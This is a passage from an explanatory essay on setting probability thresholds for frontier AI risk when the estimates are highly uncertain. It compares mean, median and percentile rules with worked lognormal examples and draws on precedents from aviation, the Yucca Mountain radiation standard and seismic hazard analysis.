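# Probability thresholds for AI capability and risk when the estimates are very uncertain

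## What a probabilistic threshold is made of

A probabilistic threshold is a limit on a probability, or on a quantity known only as a probability distribution, that should trigger an action when crossed. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used such limits. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, now publish similar safety rules that require them to add safeguards or stop once a risk or capability passes a stated level.

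Suppose a rule forbids the release of an AI system if the yearly chance that it causes a catastrophe exceeds 1%. Three equally credible risk models give estimates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%. The median is 0.1%, so the system passes, but the mean is about 1.7%, so it fails. People who agree on the evidence and the limit can still disagree about whether the system passes, because the rule doesn't specify which number to compare with the limit.

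### Risk, capability and compute

Safety engineers use the word "risk" for the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this usage to an international standard on product safety and to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 added a scenario, so that a risk describes what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. A risk threshold is therefore a limit on the likelihood of a harm of a stated size. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

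A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. One example comes from the second version of OpenAI's safety framework, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reproduce in a table of company rules. A model reaches the level "High" if, among other routes, it can automate a cyber operation from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. The sentence contains no probability at all. (Some writers count the matching safeguards as part of the threshold itself. Here the word covers only the level of ability, and the safeguards are the response.)

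Compute thresholds are set on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Compute is easy to count, but it is only loosely related to danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association of AI developers, therefore treats compute as at best a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

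At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies signed safety commitments that let them define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Most chose capabilities. A month later, Koessler and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that capability thresholds were a defensible way to make decisions but a weak foundation for them. Risk thresholds directly address harm, which is what people care about, but nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. Evaluators can test for a capability, but they cannot tell from the result alone how much harm to expect. Koessler and her colleagues therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates may also inform a decision directly, without determining it, and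 should count for more if they become more reliable.

In practice, the advice means working backwards from a risk limit to a test score. Suppose the limit is a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a cyberattack above some size. A risk model relates scores on a hacking test to that chance. If the model predicts that rise at a score of 60%, then 60% becomes the capability threshold, and from then on the company only has to run the test. This is more convenient, but it does not remove the uncertainty. Three risk models would give three different scores, and a reader of the finished rule cannot tell whether whoever set the threshold at 60% chose one of them or averaged them.

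Later work mostly keeps this order of steps, with some impatience about the last one. The Frontier Model Forum's brief calls capability thresholds an effective compromise while risk estimates remain unreliable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, found modest support for using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, with a score of 0.56 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the two sources are not independent. The survey also included a closely related statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. Respondents from the private sector, who are closest to the companies that would have to do the work, were neutral on it, averaging −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70.

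By 2026 the complaint had shifted to the missing link between capabilities and harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies still mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, and that this approach shows a harm is possible but often omits circumstances such as who the attackers are. Safeguards are then hard to justify or size because they aren't tied to a particular accident. Jackson and her colleagues want quantitative thresholds that state their uncertainty, and propose computing them with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also argues that quantifying risk models would let decision makers set and enforce concrete risk thresholds. This doesn't refute the 2024 advice, which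 already allowed for better estimates. The disagreement is over how soon the estimates will be good enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours taking likelihood into account but concedes that uncertainties compound in any estimate of it.

### A probability distribution over a probability

It may seem odd to be uncertain about a probability, which is already a statement of uncertainty. A coin makes the idea plain.

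Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when the process is fully known. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads on each toss, and seeing earlier tosses doesn't help predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. A coin drawn at random from a drawer in which half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time involves both kinds. The chance of heads on the first toss is still 50% (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5), but we don't know which type of coin was drawn. If the first toss lands heads, the chance that this is one of the 80% coins rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 68%.

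For the coin from the drawer, we have a probability distribution over the probability of heads, with half the weight on 0.2 and half on 0.8. The mean of 0.5 is enough for a bet on one toss, but not for a bet on a run of tosses. A fair coin gives ten heads in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. A coin picked at random from the drawer does so about 54 times in 1,000, because half the coins there land heads 80% of the time. Someone who recorded only "50%" would therefore underestimate the chance of ten heads in a row by a factor of more than fifty.

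The opening example has the same form as the coin, with a third of the weight on each of three risk models, which give 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%. The figure within each model describes chance, while the differences between the models reflect ignorance, which research could in principle reduce. Unlike a coin's bias, which enough tosses would reveal, the yearly chance of a catastrophe can't be measured by rerunning the year a thousand times. "The true yearly chance" has a meaning only relative to an account of how the catastrophe would come about, and analysts can draw the line between chance and ignorance in different places. One analyst may treat whether a capable group of attackers tries this year as luck, while another treats it as a fact that an intelligence service could find out.

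### The parts, in the order in which they act

Drafters have to settle seven things before anyone can tell whether a threshold has been met. A rule that leaves out any of them will still read well.

1. The event and the period fix which harm counts, how large it must be, and over what stretch of time. Drafters leave the period out when they write "a 1% risk" and stop there: a chance of 0.1% a year is a tenth of that limit over one year and nearly all of it over ten.
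2. The baseline is the world with which assessors compare the system. It goes missing when a rule speaks of "increased" risk and does not say increased over what.
3. The estimate comes from some body of data, some model and some group of people. A company leaves it unstated when it reports that risk is "low" and publishes neither the reasoning nor the spread.
4. The statistic is the single number, such as a mean, a median or a 95th percentile (the value with 95% of the distribution below it), that stands for the whole distribution. Drafters skip it when they write "the risk" as though there were only one figure.
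5. The limit is the value against which assessors hold the statistic. Words like "severe" or "meaningful" often stand where the number should be.
6. The burden of proof settles who has to show what when the evidence is inconclusive. It is absent when a rule covers only the case in which everyone can see whether the system has crossed the line.
7. The action is what the company must do next. A promise of "appropriate measures" leaves it open.

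Company thresholds tend to describe the event in more detail than the statistic or the limit. In Jackson and colleagues' table, Amazon's cyber threshold specifies the baseline (other publicly available research or tools) and the attacker (a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of hacking), but gives no probability. Google's threshold is whether a model provides enough uplift (the improvement in a person's or team's performance due to AI help) to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Expected" may refer to the statistical mean or may be ordinary English, and Google attached no figure to it. OpenAI was more specific about the size of the event. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave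 this definition only partial credit as a statement of the company's risk tolerance, because "thousands" is loose and OpenAI did not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to the definition.

The choice of baseline deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies increasingly assess marginal risk, the amount of risk a model adds to a baseline, and that some have begun to use their competitors' models as the baseline. They consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general. But Ziosi and colleagues, who list other baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world and the company's own previous model, warn that a moving baseline can conceal a steady rise in risk. For example, if a company allows each release to add at most one percentage point of risk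 over the last, and five releases each add 0.4, every release passes even though the total has risen by two points.

The limit need not be a single line. Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported this arrangement, with an upper line (average rating 1.25), a lower line (0.91) and, between them, a duty to reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). They agreed more strongly that thresholds should account for uncertainties (1.38) than that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers (0.62). They also agreed that crossing a risk threshold should lead a company to scrutinise the system further before deployment (1.49), but a strict rule against deploying a system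 over the limit averaged 0.00, mainly because they did not trust the estimates.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation has a probability threshold backed by trustworthy estimates. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The threshold specifies an event (such a failure), a period (one flight-hour) and a limit (one in a billion).

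Checking this figure by counting crashes would take too long, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of parts, which they know from long service, and from a good understanding of how the parts fail together. Where such data are plentiful, the epistemic spread is narrow and the mean and median are close, so the choice between them seldom changes whether the risk is judged to meet the threshold.

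At the AI Action Summit in early 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought people from aviation and nuclear power together with AI companies and the EU's AI Office, and they discussed whether AI developers can borrow the method. Choi and Rogers (2025), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, record two reasons for doubt. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to count. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to say in advance what might go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum adds that AI may fail in unprecedented ways, and that the harm depends on interactions between technology and society that are hard to model. Some participants at the summit countered that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

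The nuclear precedent answers the point about novelty well. It is a weaker answer to the point about generality, since a reactor has one job and a limited set of ways to release radiation, while a language model has as many uses as its users can think of. Incidents are also scarcer in some domains than in others. Choi and Rogers report a warning against holding every domain to the same standard, because cybercrime is an established problem and risks from autonomous AI are newer. There have since been documented cases of cyber misuse. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025, and a state-sponsored spying campaign later that year in which, by Anthropic's account, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Such cases help to estimate how often attackers try and how far they get. They are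 of little help in estimating the risk of the rare, very large event that a catastrophe limit concerns, where the distribution stays so wide that the choice of statistic determines whether the estimate exceeds the limit.

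## How the mean, the median and a percentile give different verdicts

The wider a distribution is, the further apart its mean, median and 95th percentile usually lie. For the lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities known only to within some factor, these gaps have exact formulas.

### The lognormal distribution

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. It is always positive, and is as likely to be more than ten times its median as less than a tenth of it. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, calls the lognormal a good choice for uncertain failure rates because it excludes negative values and has a long right tail. That tail pulls the mean above the median. For example, the average of ten times the median and a tenth of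 it is about five times the median.

To get the formula, write the quantity as m × exp(σZ), where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ measures the spread. Half of Z's values lie below zero, so m is the median. The mean is m times the average of exp(σZ), which is the integral over all z of exp(σz − z²/2)/√(2π). The exponent σz − z²/2 is equal to σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2. The integral is therefore exp(σ²/2) times the area under a bell curve centred on σ, and that area is 1. Hence:

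mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Analysts often state the spread as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. Since 95% of Z's values lie below 1.645, the error factor is exp(1.645σ), so σ = ln(error factor)/1.645.

| Error factor | σ | Mean ÷ median | Share of the distribution below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 63% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 85% |

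### One estimate against one limit

Suppose the limit is 0.2% a year and an AI system's estimated risk is lognormal, with a median of 0.1% and an error factor of 10. The system passes if the limit applies to the median, but fails if it applies to the mean, which is 0.27%, or to the 95th percentile, which is 1%. The chance that the true risk is over the limit is about 31%. This is because the limit is twice the median, and ln 2 divided by 1.40, the standard deviation of the log of the risk, is 0.50, which a standard normal variable exceeds about 31% of the time.

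Now keep the median at 0.1% and change only the spread.

| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of being over 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.27% | 1% | 31% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.85% | 3% | 37% |

The 95th percentile goes over the limit once the error factor passes 2, and the mean once it passes about 7. The median never does. A median rule amounts to requiring that the system be more likely than not to be under the limit, and the last column can approach 50% without reaching it, however little anyone knows. (A lognormal has no ceiling, whereas a probability stops at 100%. This makes no practical difference in the top two rows. In the bottom row, counting every impossible value as 100% lowers the mean from 0.85% to 0.80%.)

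Using the tables requires knowing which statistic the central estimate is, and engineers often don't say. Britton and his colleagues consider a contractor's report that gives only a failure rate of 50 per million hours. If 50 is the mean, raising the error factor from 3 to 9 leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the median from 40 to 20. If 50 is the median, the same change raises the mean from 62 to 122. If 50 is the mode, the single most likely value, the mean rises from 98 to 727. In a hypothetical choice between a proven component and a redundant replacement built from less reliable parts, the design that looked safer depended on which statistic the estimates were taken to be. Britton and his colleagues recommend treating an unlabelled figure as the median, and warn that the usual practice of treating it as the mean makes added uncertainty look like lower risk.

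People who think in terms of the most likely value can misjudge their own mean badly. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, studied how assessors assign safety-critical software to the bands of an international standard. One band covers failure probabilities between 0.1% and 1% per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. If an assessor's judgement is lognormal with a most likely value of 0.3%, the mean rises above 1% once their confidence that the failure probability is below 1% drops below about 67%. They also put a worked safety case to 12 experts. Three had strong doubts and gave very high failure rates. The others were about 90% confident that the system was in the band or better, yet the average failure probability implied by their answers was 1%, the band's upper limit. Twelve people are too few to say much about experts in general,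 but their answers show that someone can be highly confident in a claim that their mean barely supports.

### Why the probability of a single event is a mean

By the law of total probability, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each possible state of the world, weighted by how probable each state is. If exactly one of the three equally credible models from the opening example is right, then the probability of a catastrophe this year is

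(1/3 × 0.01%) + (1/3 × 0.1%) + (1/3 × 5%) ≈ 1.7%.

With a continuous distribution an integral replaces the sum, but it is still the mean. The median plays no part in the calculation.

The classic statement is Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), from nuclear risk analysis. It uses "frequency" for the share of trials in which something happens, even if the trials are imaginary, and "probability" for a degree of belief. It describes uncertain knowledge of a risk with a curve of probability over frequency, the same kind of curve as the distribution for the coin from the drawer. For someone who has drawn such a curve for a coin, the probability of heads on the next toss is the curve's mean. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached the same result by considering the number a person would adopt as the probability if they knew it. He argued that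 until they know it, consistency requires them to use the mean of their distribution for that number, "not the median as is sometimes suggested". He said the same of any decision they must make without learning more. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* takes the same position on earthquakes, where the choice of statistic has long been disputed.

Suppose an insurer covers 3,000 unrelated systems, a third of them at each of the three risk levels, and cannot tell which systems are at which level. The median estimate for every system is 0.1%, so an insurer who priced by the median would collect enough to cover three catastrophes a year but should expect 51.

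Unlike medians, means also add up across hazards. If ten independent hazards each have a 40% chance of carrying a 1% yearly risk and a 60% chance of carrying none, each has a median risk of zero, but the median of their combined risk is about 4%. A company that checked them one at a time against a median rule would report no risk. The verdict under a median rule can therefore depend on how finely the company divides up its hazards.

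One objection is that 1.7% isn't the chance of anything. None of the three models gives that figure, and if the year were rerun many times, the share of years with a catastrophe would settle near 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%. Marzocchi and Jordan (2017), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*, use the mean earthquake hazard to argue that neither of the standard views of probability is adequate alone. A strict frequentist treats all probability as chance variation and a strict subjectivist treats all of it as ignorance, so neither can represent ignorance about a chance. They propose defining the chance part using sequences of observations whose order carries no information, which would let scientists test expert models against data. The objection matters less for a decision than it seems to, because a company that has to release or hold back this year needs a single degree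 of belief, and 1.7% follows from its own weights, whether or not those weights deserve trust.

### What the mean depends on

In the three-model example, the 5% model supplies 98% of the mean. If the limit is 1% and the other two models share the remaining weight equally, the system passes only if the 5% model has less than 19% of the weight. The verdict therefore depends on a judgement about how much weight to give the model with the highest estimate, and hardly at all on how carefully the other two estimates were worked out. The model with the highest estimate is often the one with the least evidence for or against it.

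The same thing happens in the lognormal case, where the top 5% of the distribution supplies about 16% of the mean at an error factor of 3, 40% at 10 and 66% at 30. Nobody has good data on the top 5% of such a distribution, and people tend to underestimate how far it extends. Britton and his colleagues warn that experts who are asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles are likely to give values closer to the 25th and 75th. Suppose an expert states a median of 0.1% and an error factor of 3. The mean is then 0.125%, which is under a limit of 0.2%. But if the stated "95th percentile" is really the 75th, the true error factor is nearly 15 and the mean is 0.38%, which is over the limit. The median is 0.1% either way because it doesn't depend on how far the tail extends, so errors in the tail don't affect it, but it also doesn't reflect danger there.

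A rule may also have a purpose that the mean doesn't serve. Kaplan and Garrick read the 90th percentile of their curve as the frequency that the analyst is 90% sure isn't exceeded. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, point out that an engineering requirement such as "no more than one failure in 100,000 demands" has at least two readings. It can limit the mean, or it can require a minimum confidence that the true value is under the limit. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm should take the first reading. A regulator who has to assure the neighbours of a particular plant that it is safe may prefer the second, because a low mean is little comfort to them if the plant's true failure probability turns out to be high.

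A percentile rule ignores everything above the chosen percentile. If a system has a 4% chance of being certain to cause a catastrophe and a 96% chance of being harmless, the mean probability of catastrophe is 4%, but the 95th percentile is zero. The system would pass any limit on the 95th percentile, however strict.

Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the highest mean that is consistent with a given statement of confidence. If an assessor has a doubt of x that the failure probability is below y, the most pessimistic distribution puts probability x on certain failure and the remaining 1 − x on a failure probability of y. The mean is then x + y − xy. An assessor who is 95% sure that a risk is below 0.1% has therefore guaranteed only that the mean is no more than about 5.1%, and would need to be 99.1% sure to guarantee a mean under 1%. With an assurance that the risk can't exceed 10%, the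 worst-case mean at 95% confidence falls to 0.6%. But Bloomfield and colleagues consider assurances of that kind harder to defend, and it's difficult to imagine how one could be defended for a catastrophe by a route that nobody has yet seen. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates the confidence that a decision requires from the confidence that an argument provides, and a percentile written into a rule sets only the confidence required.

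### Fifty deployments

Even a mean that everyone accepts is not enough once a company takes the same risk repeatedly. Compare two AI systems.

- The steady system has a risk of exactly 1% per deployment. Over 50 deployments the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39.5%.
- The doubtful system has a 10% chance of carrying a 10% risk per deployment and a 90% chance of carrying none. Its mean is also 1%. Over 50 deployments the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>), or just under 10%.

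A limit on the mean risk per deployment treats the doubtful system and the steady one alike. A 2% limit on the 95th percentile rules out the doubtful system, whose 95th percentile is 10%, but allows the steady one, even though the steady one is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe over the whole programme.

For a given mean risk, uncertainty about the true risk makes a long run without a catastrophe more likely. Strigini and Wright prove that if the mean probability of failure per demand is q, the chance of at least one failure in t demands lies between q and 1 − (1 − q)<sup>t</sup>. The chance is highest when the risk is known to be exactly q, and lowest when the system either fails every time or never fails. In one of their examples, a system has a mean a hundred times worse than its rival's (1% against 0.01%) but is almost ten times less likely to fail at some point in 1,000 demands,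 because nearly all of its risk comes from a small chance that it is thoroughly broken.

Using the mean as though it were the true value therefore errs on the side of caution in this setting, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Strigini and Wright note that if a developer and a regulator have agreed on a mean, and the regulator then insists on a wide range around it out of prudence, the wider range raises the predicted chance of a life without accidents.

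This comparison assumes that the first catastrophe ends the programme and that all 50 deployments share the same unknown risk. If deployments continue after a catastrophe, both systems cause half a catastrophe on average. The steady one has a 1% chance each time, and the doubtful one has a 10% chance of causing about five. Myers (1993) illustrated the second condition in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, using simulated runs of 100 trials in which the chance of success was equally likely to be 25% or 75%. When he drew the chance afresh for every trial, the results were the same as for a known 50%. When he drew it once per run, the results split into two clusters, one good and one bad. Fifty deployments of one model with a possible hidden flaw resemble the single draw. If the deployments are of 50 unrelated models from different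 developers, they are closer to the fresh draws, and the chance of at least one catastrophe goes back to 39.5%.

Analysts should work out the chance of a catastrophe over the whole programme under each risk model and then take the mean of the results. Averaging the risk per deployment first and compounding it afterwards gives the wrong answer, which is 39.5% for the doubtful system. The mean risk per deployment is not enough to calculate the programme's risk because, as Howard showed, the probability of a given number of events in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution, that is, on the averages of the probability, its square, its cube and so on up to the nth power.

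### New evidence and the decision to look for it

If a decision is final and concerns a single event, only the mean of the probability distribution matters. Some decision theorists concluded from this that describing uncertainty about probabilities is a waste of effort. Myers quotes the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman as saying that a point value and a full distribution lead to "exactly the same decision". *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) argues more cautiously that such descriptions often have no value as information for the decision maker.

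The objection holds only if the company can't learn more before it acts. Suppose the benefit of releasing a system is 1% of the harm a catastrophe would do, which is one way to justify a 1% limit. With the three equally credible models, the mean risk is 1.7%, so the company should hold the system back and gains nothing. A study that revealed the right model would let the company release the system under two of the three models, for an average gain of about 0.6% of the harm from a catastrophe. If the risk were known to be exactly 1.7%, the study would be worth nothing. The mean is the same in both situations, so the company needs to know the spread to decide whether to pay for the study.

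Research can also move the mean and the median in opposite directions. The system discussed earlier has a median risk of 0.1%, an error factor of 10 and a limit of 0.2% on the mean. If a new study estimates the risk at 0.17% with an error factor of 3.5, combining it with the earlier estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives a median of 0.15% and an error factor of about 3. The median rises by half, but the mean falls from 0.27% to 0.19% because the study makes very high values much less credible. The system now passes the limit it failed before.

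The reverse happens when evidence suggests that a system is either harmless or dangerous rather than something in between. If the weights on the three models shift from a third each to 55% on the 0.01% model, 5% on the 0.1% model and 40% on the 5% model, the median falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, while the mean rises from 1.7% to 2.0%. A company could then truthfully report either that its central estimate of the risk had fallen by 90% or that the chance of a catastrophe had risen.

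The choice of statistic also affects whether a developer wants to investigate the risk. Suppose again that the models have equal weights and the limit is 1%, and that a study would show which model is right. Under a median rule, the system already passes. The study has a one-in-three chance of getting it blocked and can't improve the verdict, so a developer who cares only about passing won't commission it. If the limit applies to the mean or the 95th percentile, the system fails without the study and has a two-in-three chance of passing with it, so the same developer has good reason to pay for one.

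A limit on the mean maintains that incentive only until the weight on the 5% model falls below 19%, when the system passes. Under a limit on the 95th percentile, the same thing happens when the weight falls below 5%. Under any of these rules, once the system passes, further study can only hurt the developer, who therefore has no selfish reason to do it. The choice of statistic determines how much weight the 5% model can have before the system fails, and in this example the median allows almost 50%.

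Since a mean or a high percentile depends so heavily on the worst model, developers may find it easier to argue for giving that model less weight than to test it. Reviewers should be more willing to accept a narrower distribution if it comes from trials than if it comes from argument. Bloomfield and his colleagues describe how testing and operating experience cut off the tail of high failure rates, which raises confidence and quickly lowers the mean. The doubtful system's mean risk would fall from 1% to 0.37% after ten deployments without a catastrophe, and to less than 0.01% after fifty, while a single catastrophe would raise it to 10%. The steady system's mean risk would stay at 1% throughout. They also raise the possibility of giving a system a provisional rating and improving it after a period in service, with the extra risk during that period counted in the analysis. For catastrophic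 harms, this is attractive only if the trial can take place somewhere a failure does no damage.

Fear of blame is another reason to prefer a narrow distribution. Strigini and Wright observe that developers and regulators have reason to choose a system with a predictable risk even when an unpredictable one is less likely to have an accident, because the people who approved the unpredictable system would be condemned if it turned out to have been highly dangerous all along. They cite the European rocket Ariane 5, whose first launch was bound to fail because of a design fault. They suggest that if the cause had been a fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each flight, many people would have blamed bad luck.

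## How regulators chose a statistic for nuclear waste and earthquakes

The US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to limit the radiation dose that people living nearby could receive from the repository, and decide how long the limit would apply. In 2005 it proposed using the median of the estimated doses for the distant future, but by 2008 it had gone back to the mean. Engineers who estimate earthquake hazard at nuclear plants have had a similar argument for decades.

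### The Yucca Mountain standard

Congress divided the decision among three agencies. EPA sets the dose limits, the Department of Energy must show that its repository would meet them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether it has done so. Congress also required EPA's limits to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in 1995.

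EPA's first standard, issued in June 2001, allowed a radiation dose of 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years after the repository closed. Natural sources give the average American about 300 millirem a year. The limit protects a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, drinks two litres of it a day, and eats and lives like the people of nearby Amargosa Valley (Clark 2009, *The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Public Health and Safety Standards*).

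EPA stopped at 10,000 years because projections beyond that are so uncertain. The academy had found no scientific basis for that cut-off, and said some important exposures might come only after several hundred thousand years. It recommended judging the repository at the time of greatest risk within the period when the local geology would stay stable, which it put at around a million years. Nevada, an environmental group and others sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off as inconsistent with the academy's advice. The court left in place the 15-millirem limit, which nobody had challenged.

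In August 2005, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* proposed a two-part standard. For the first 10,000 years after closure, the limit would stay at 15 millirem, and the Energy Department would compare the mean of its projected doses with that limit. From then until a million years after closure, the limit would be 350 millirem, and the department would use the median.

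The department projects doses by running a model of the repository with many combinations of values for the uncertain quantities. EPA (2008) gave two reasons the agency had preferred the median for the later period. A few combinations can give very high doses, which can pull the mean above most of the results. Modellers who are unsure also tend to add pessimistic assumptions, which can raise the mean further. The figure of 350 millirem was the difference in natural background radiation between Amargosa Valley and Colorado. Even with leaks, a resident of the valley in the far future would therefore receive no more radiation than people in some other parts of the country already receive from nature.

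Most commenters on the 350-millirem standard opposed it, saying it was higher than any earlier standard and unfair to future generations. Many also objected to using the median, which they considered too lax, likely to discount the scenarios with high exposures, and contrary to the academy's advice. They were right about the high-exposure scenarios, because the median doesn't depend on how high the doses above it are.

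The proposal also raised an ethical objection about equal protection, since radiation rules normally give everyone the same legal limit. It would have set a limit of 15 millirem for someone living 9,000 years after closure, using a statistic that takes account of the worst outcomes, but a limit 23 times as high for someone living 2,000 years later, using a statistic that ignores them. Greater uncertainty about the later person's dose is an odd reason to stop counting the high values, because the danger of that uncertainty is that the dose could be high.

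EPA gave way on the statistic and only partly on the limit. The final rule of October 2008 applies the arithmetic mean to both periods and lowers the later limit from 350 to 100 millirem. The reason for the mean was mainly legal. The academy had recommended "that the mean values of calculations be the basis for comparison", and the law required EPA to be consistent with the academy. That doesn't settle whether EPA had been wrong about extreme results. (The word "arithmetic" matters here, because the geometric mean of a lognormal distribution is its median.)

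EPA kept two limits because it thought holding a million-year projection to 15 millirem was unrealistic. Clark adds that international bodies recommend 100 millirem as the most that members of the public should receive above background, excluding medical exposure. EPA considered that level protective at any date, so people in the far future would get a weaker limit but still an accepted one. Switzerland, the only country with a numerical limit for so long a period, had set 10 millirem for all times.

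The NRC wrote the 100 millirem dose limit and the arithmetic mean into its licensing rules in March 2009. *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (NRC, 2009) also specified the distribution of one input to the dose calculation, the rate at which water seeps through the repository. That rate depends on the future climate, which nobody can predict over such a long period. The NRC therefore told the applicant, the Energy Department, to draw the rate from a truncated lognormal distribution between 10 and 100 millimetres a year, with a mean of 37, instead of choosing its own distribution. The NRC had first proposed a range of 13 to 64 and widened it after public comment.

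### How much stricter the final rule was

The limit for the later period fell by a factor of 3.5, and the change of statistic made the rule stricter still, by an amount that depends on the spread of the projected doses. If those doses are lognormal, the formula from the previous section gives the highest median dose that passes under each version.

| Error factor | Highest passing median, 2005 proposal | Highest passing median, 2008 rule | Times stricter |
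|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 350 millirem | 80 millirem | 4.4 |
| 10 | 350 millirem | 38 millirem | 9.3 |
| 30 | 350 millirem | 12 millirem | 30 |

When the error factor is above about 13, switching from the median to the mean tightens the rule more than lowering the dose limit does. Comparing only the two limits would not show this. At an error factor of 10, a repository that just met the proposed limit would have had a mean dose of about 930 millirem, more than nine times what the final rule allows.

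A mean also depends on which events the modellers include. EPA let the Energy Department leave out any event with a yearly probability below one in 100 million, or a 1% chance over a million years. Some commenters wanted a cut-off a hundred times lower, at one in 10 billion, because the period had become a hundred times longer. Others wanted no cut-off, since a very unlikely event would get very little weight. EPA replied that the evidence for such probabilities comes from the geological record, and the rocks at the site are only about 10 million years old. An event with a yearly probability of one in 10 billion may never have happened in the Earth's history, so analysts would be guessing.

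EPA's reply is reasonable, but the cut-off matters more under a mean than it would have under a median. Suppose an event just under the cut-off would expose people to 10,000 millirem in every later year. By the end of the period, there is a 1% chance that it has happened, so the event alone would bring the mean dose to the 100 millirem limit while barely changing the median.

A cut-off can be awkward to apply when the probability is itself uncertain, as it was for volcanoes. Researchers' estimates of the yearly chance that a volcano would disrupt the repository ranged from about five in 10 billion to one in a million, a factor of nearly 2,000, and the cut-off fell within that range. EPA avoided a dispute over which estimate to use by requiring the department to analyse volcanic events regardless.

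### Logic trees and their curves

Earthquake engineers need to know how much shaking a structure should withstand. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis combines the uncertainties about where earthquakes will happen, how large they will be and how strongly the ground will shake (Baker 2015, *Intro to PSHA*). It produces a hazard curve, which shows the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level.

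Seismologists disagree about the models used in the calculation, so they usually arrange the alternatives in a logic tree. Each fork is an unsettled question, and each branch is one possible answer with a weight. Each path through the tree combines one answer to every question and gives one complete hazard curve. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, built a simple tree for two Italian cities from five models of how often earthquakes occur and three of how the ground shakes, which gave 15 curves for each city.

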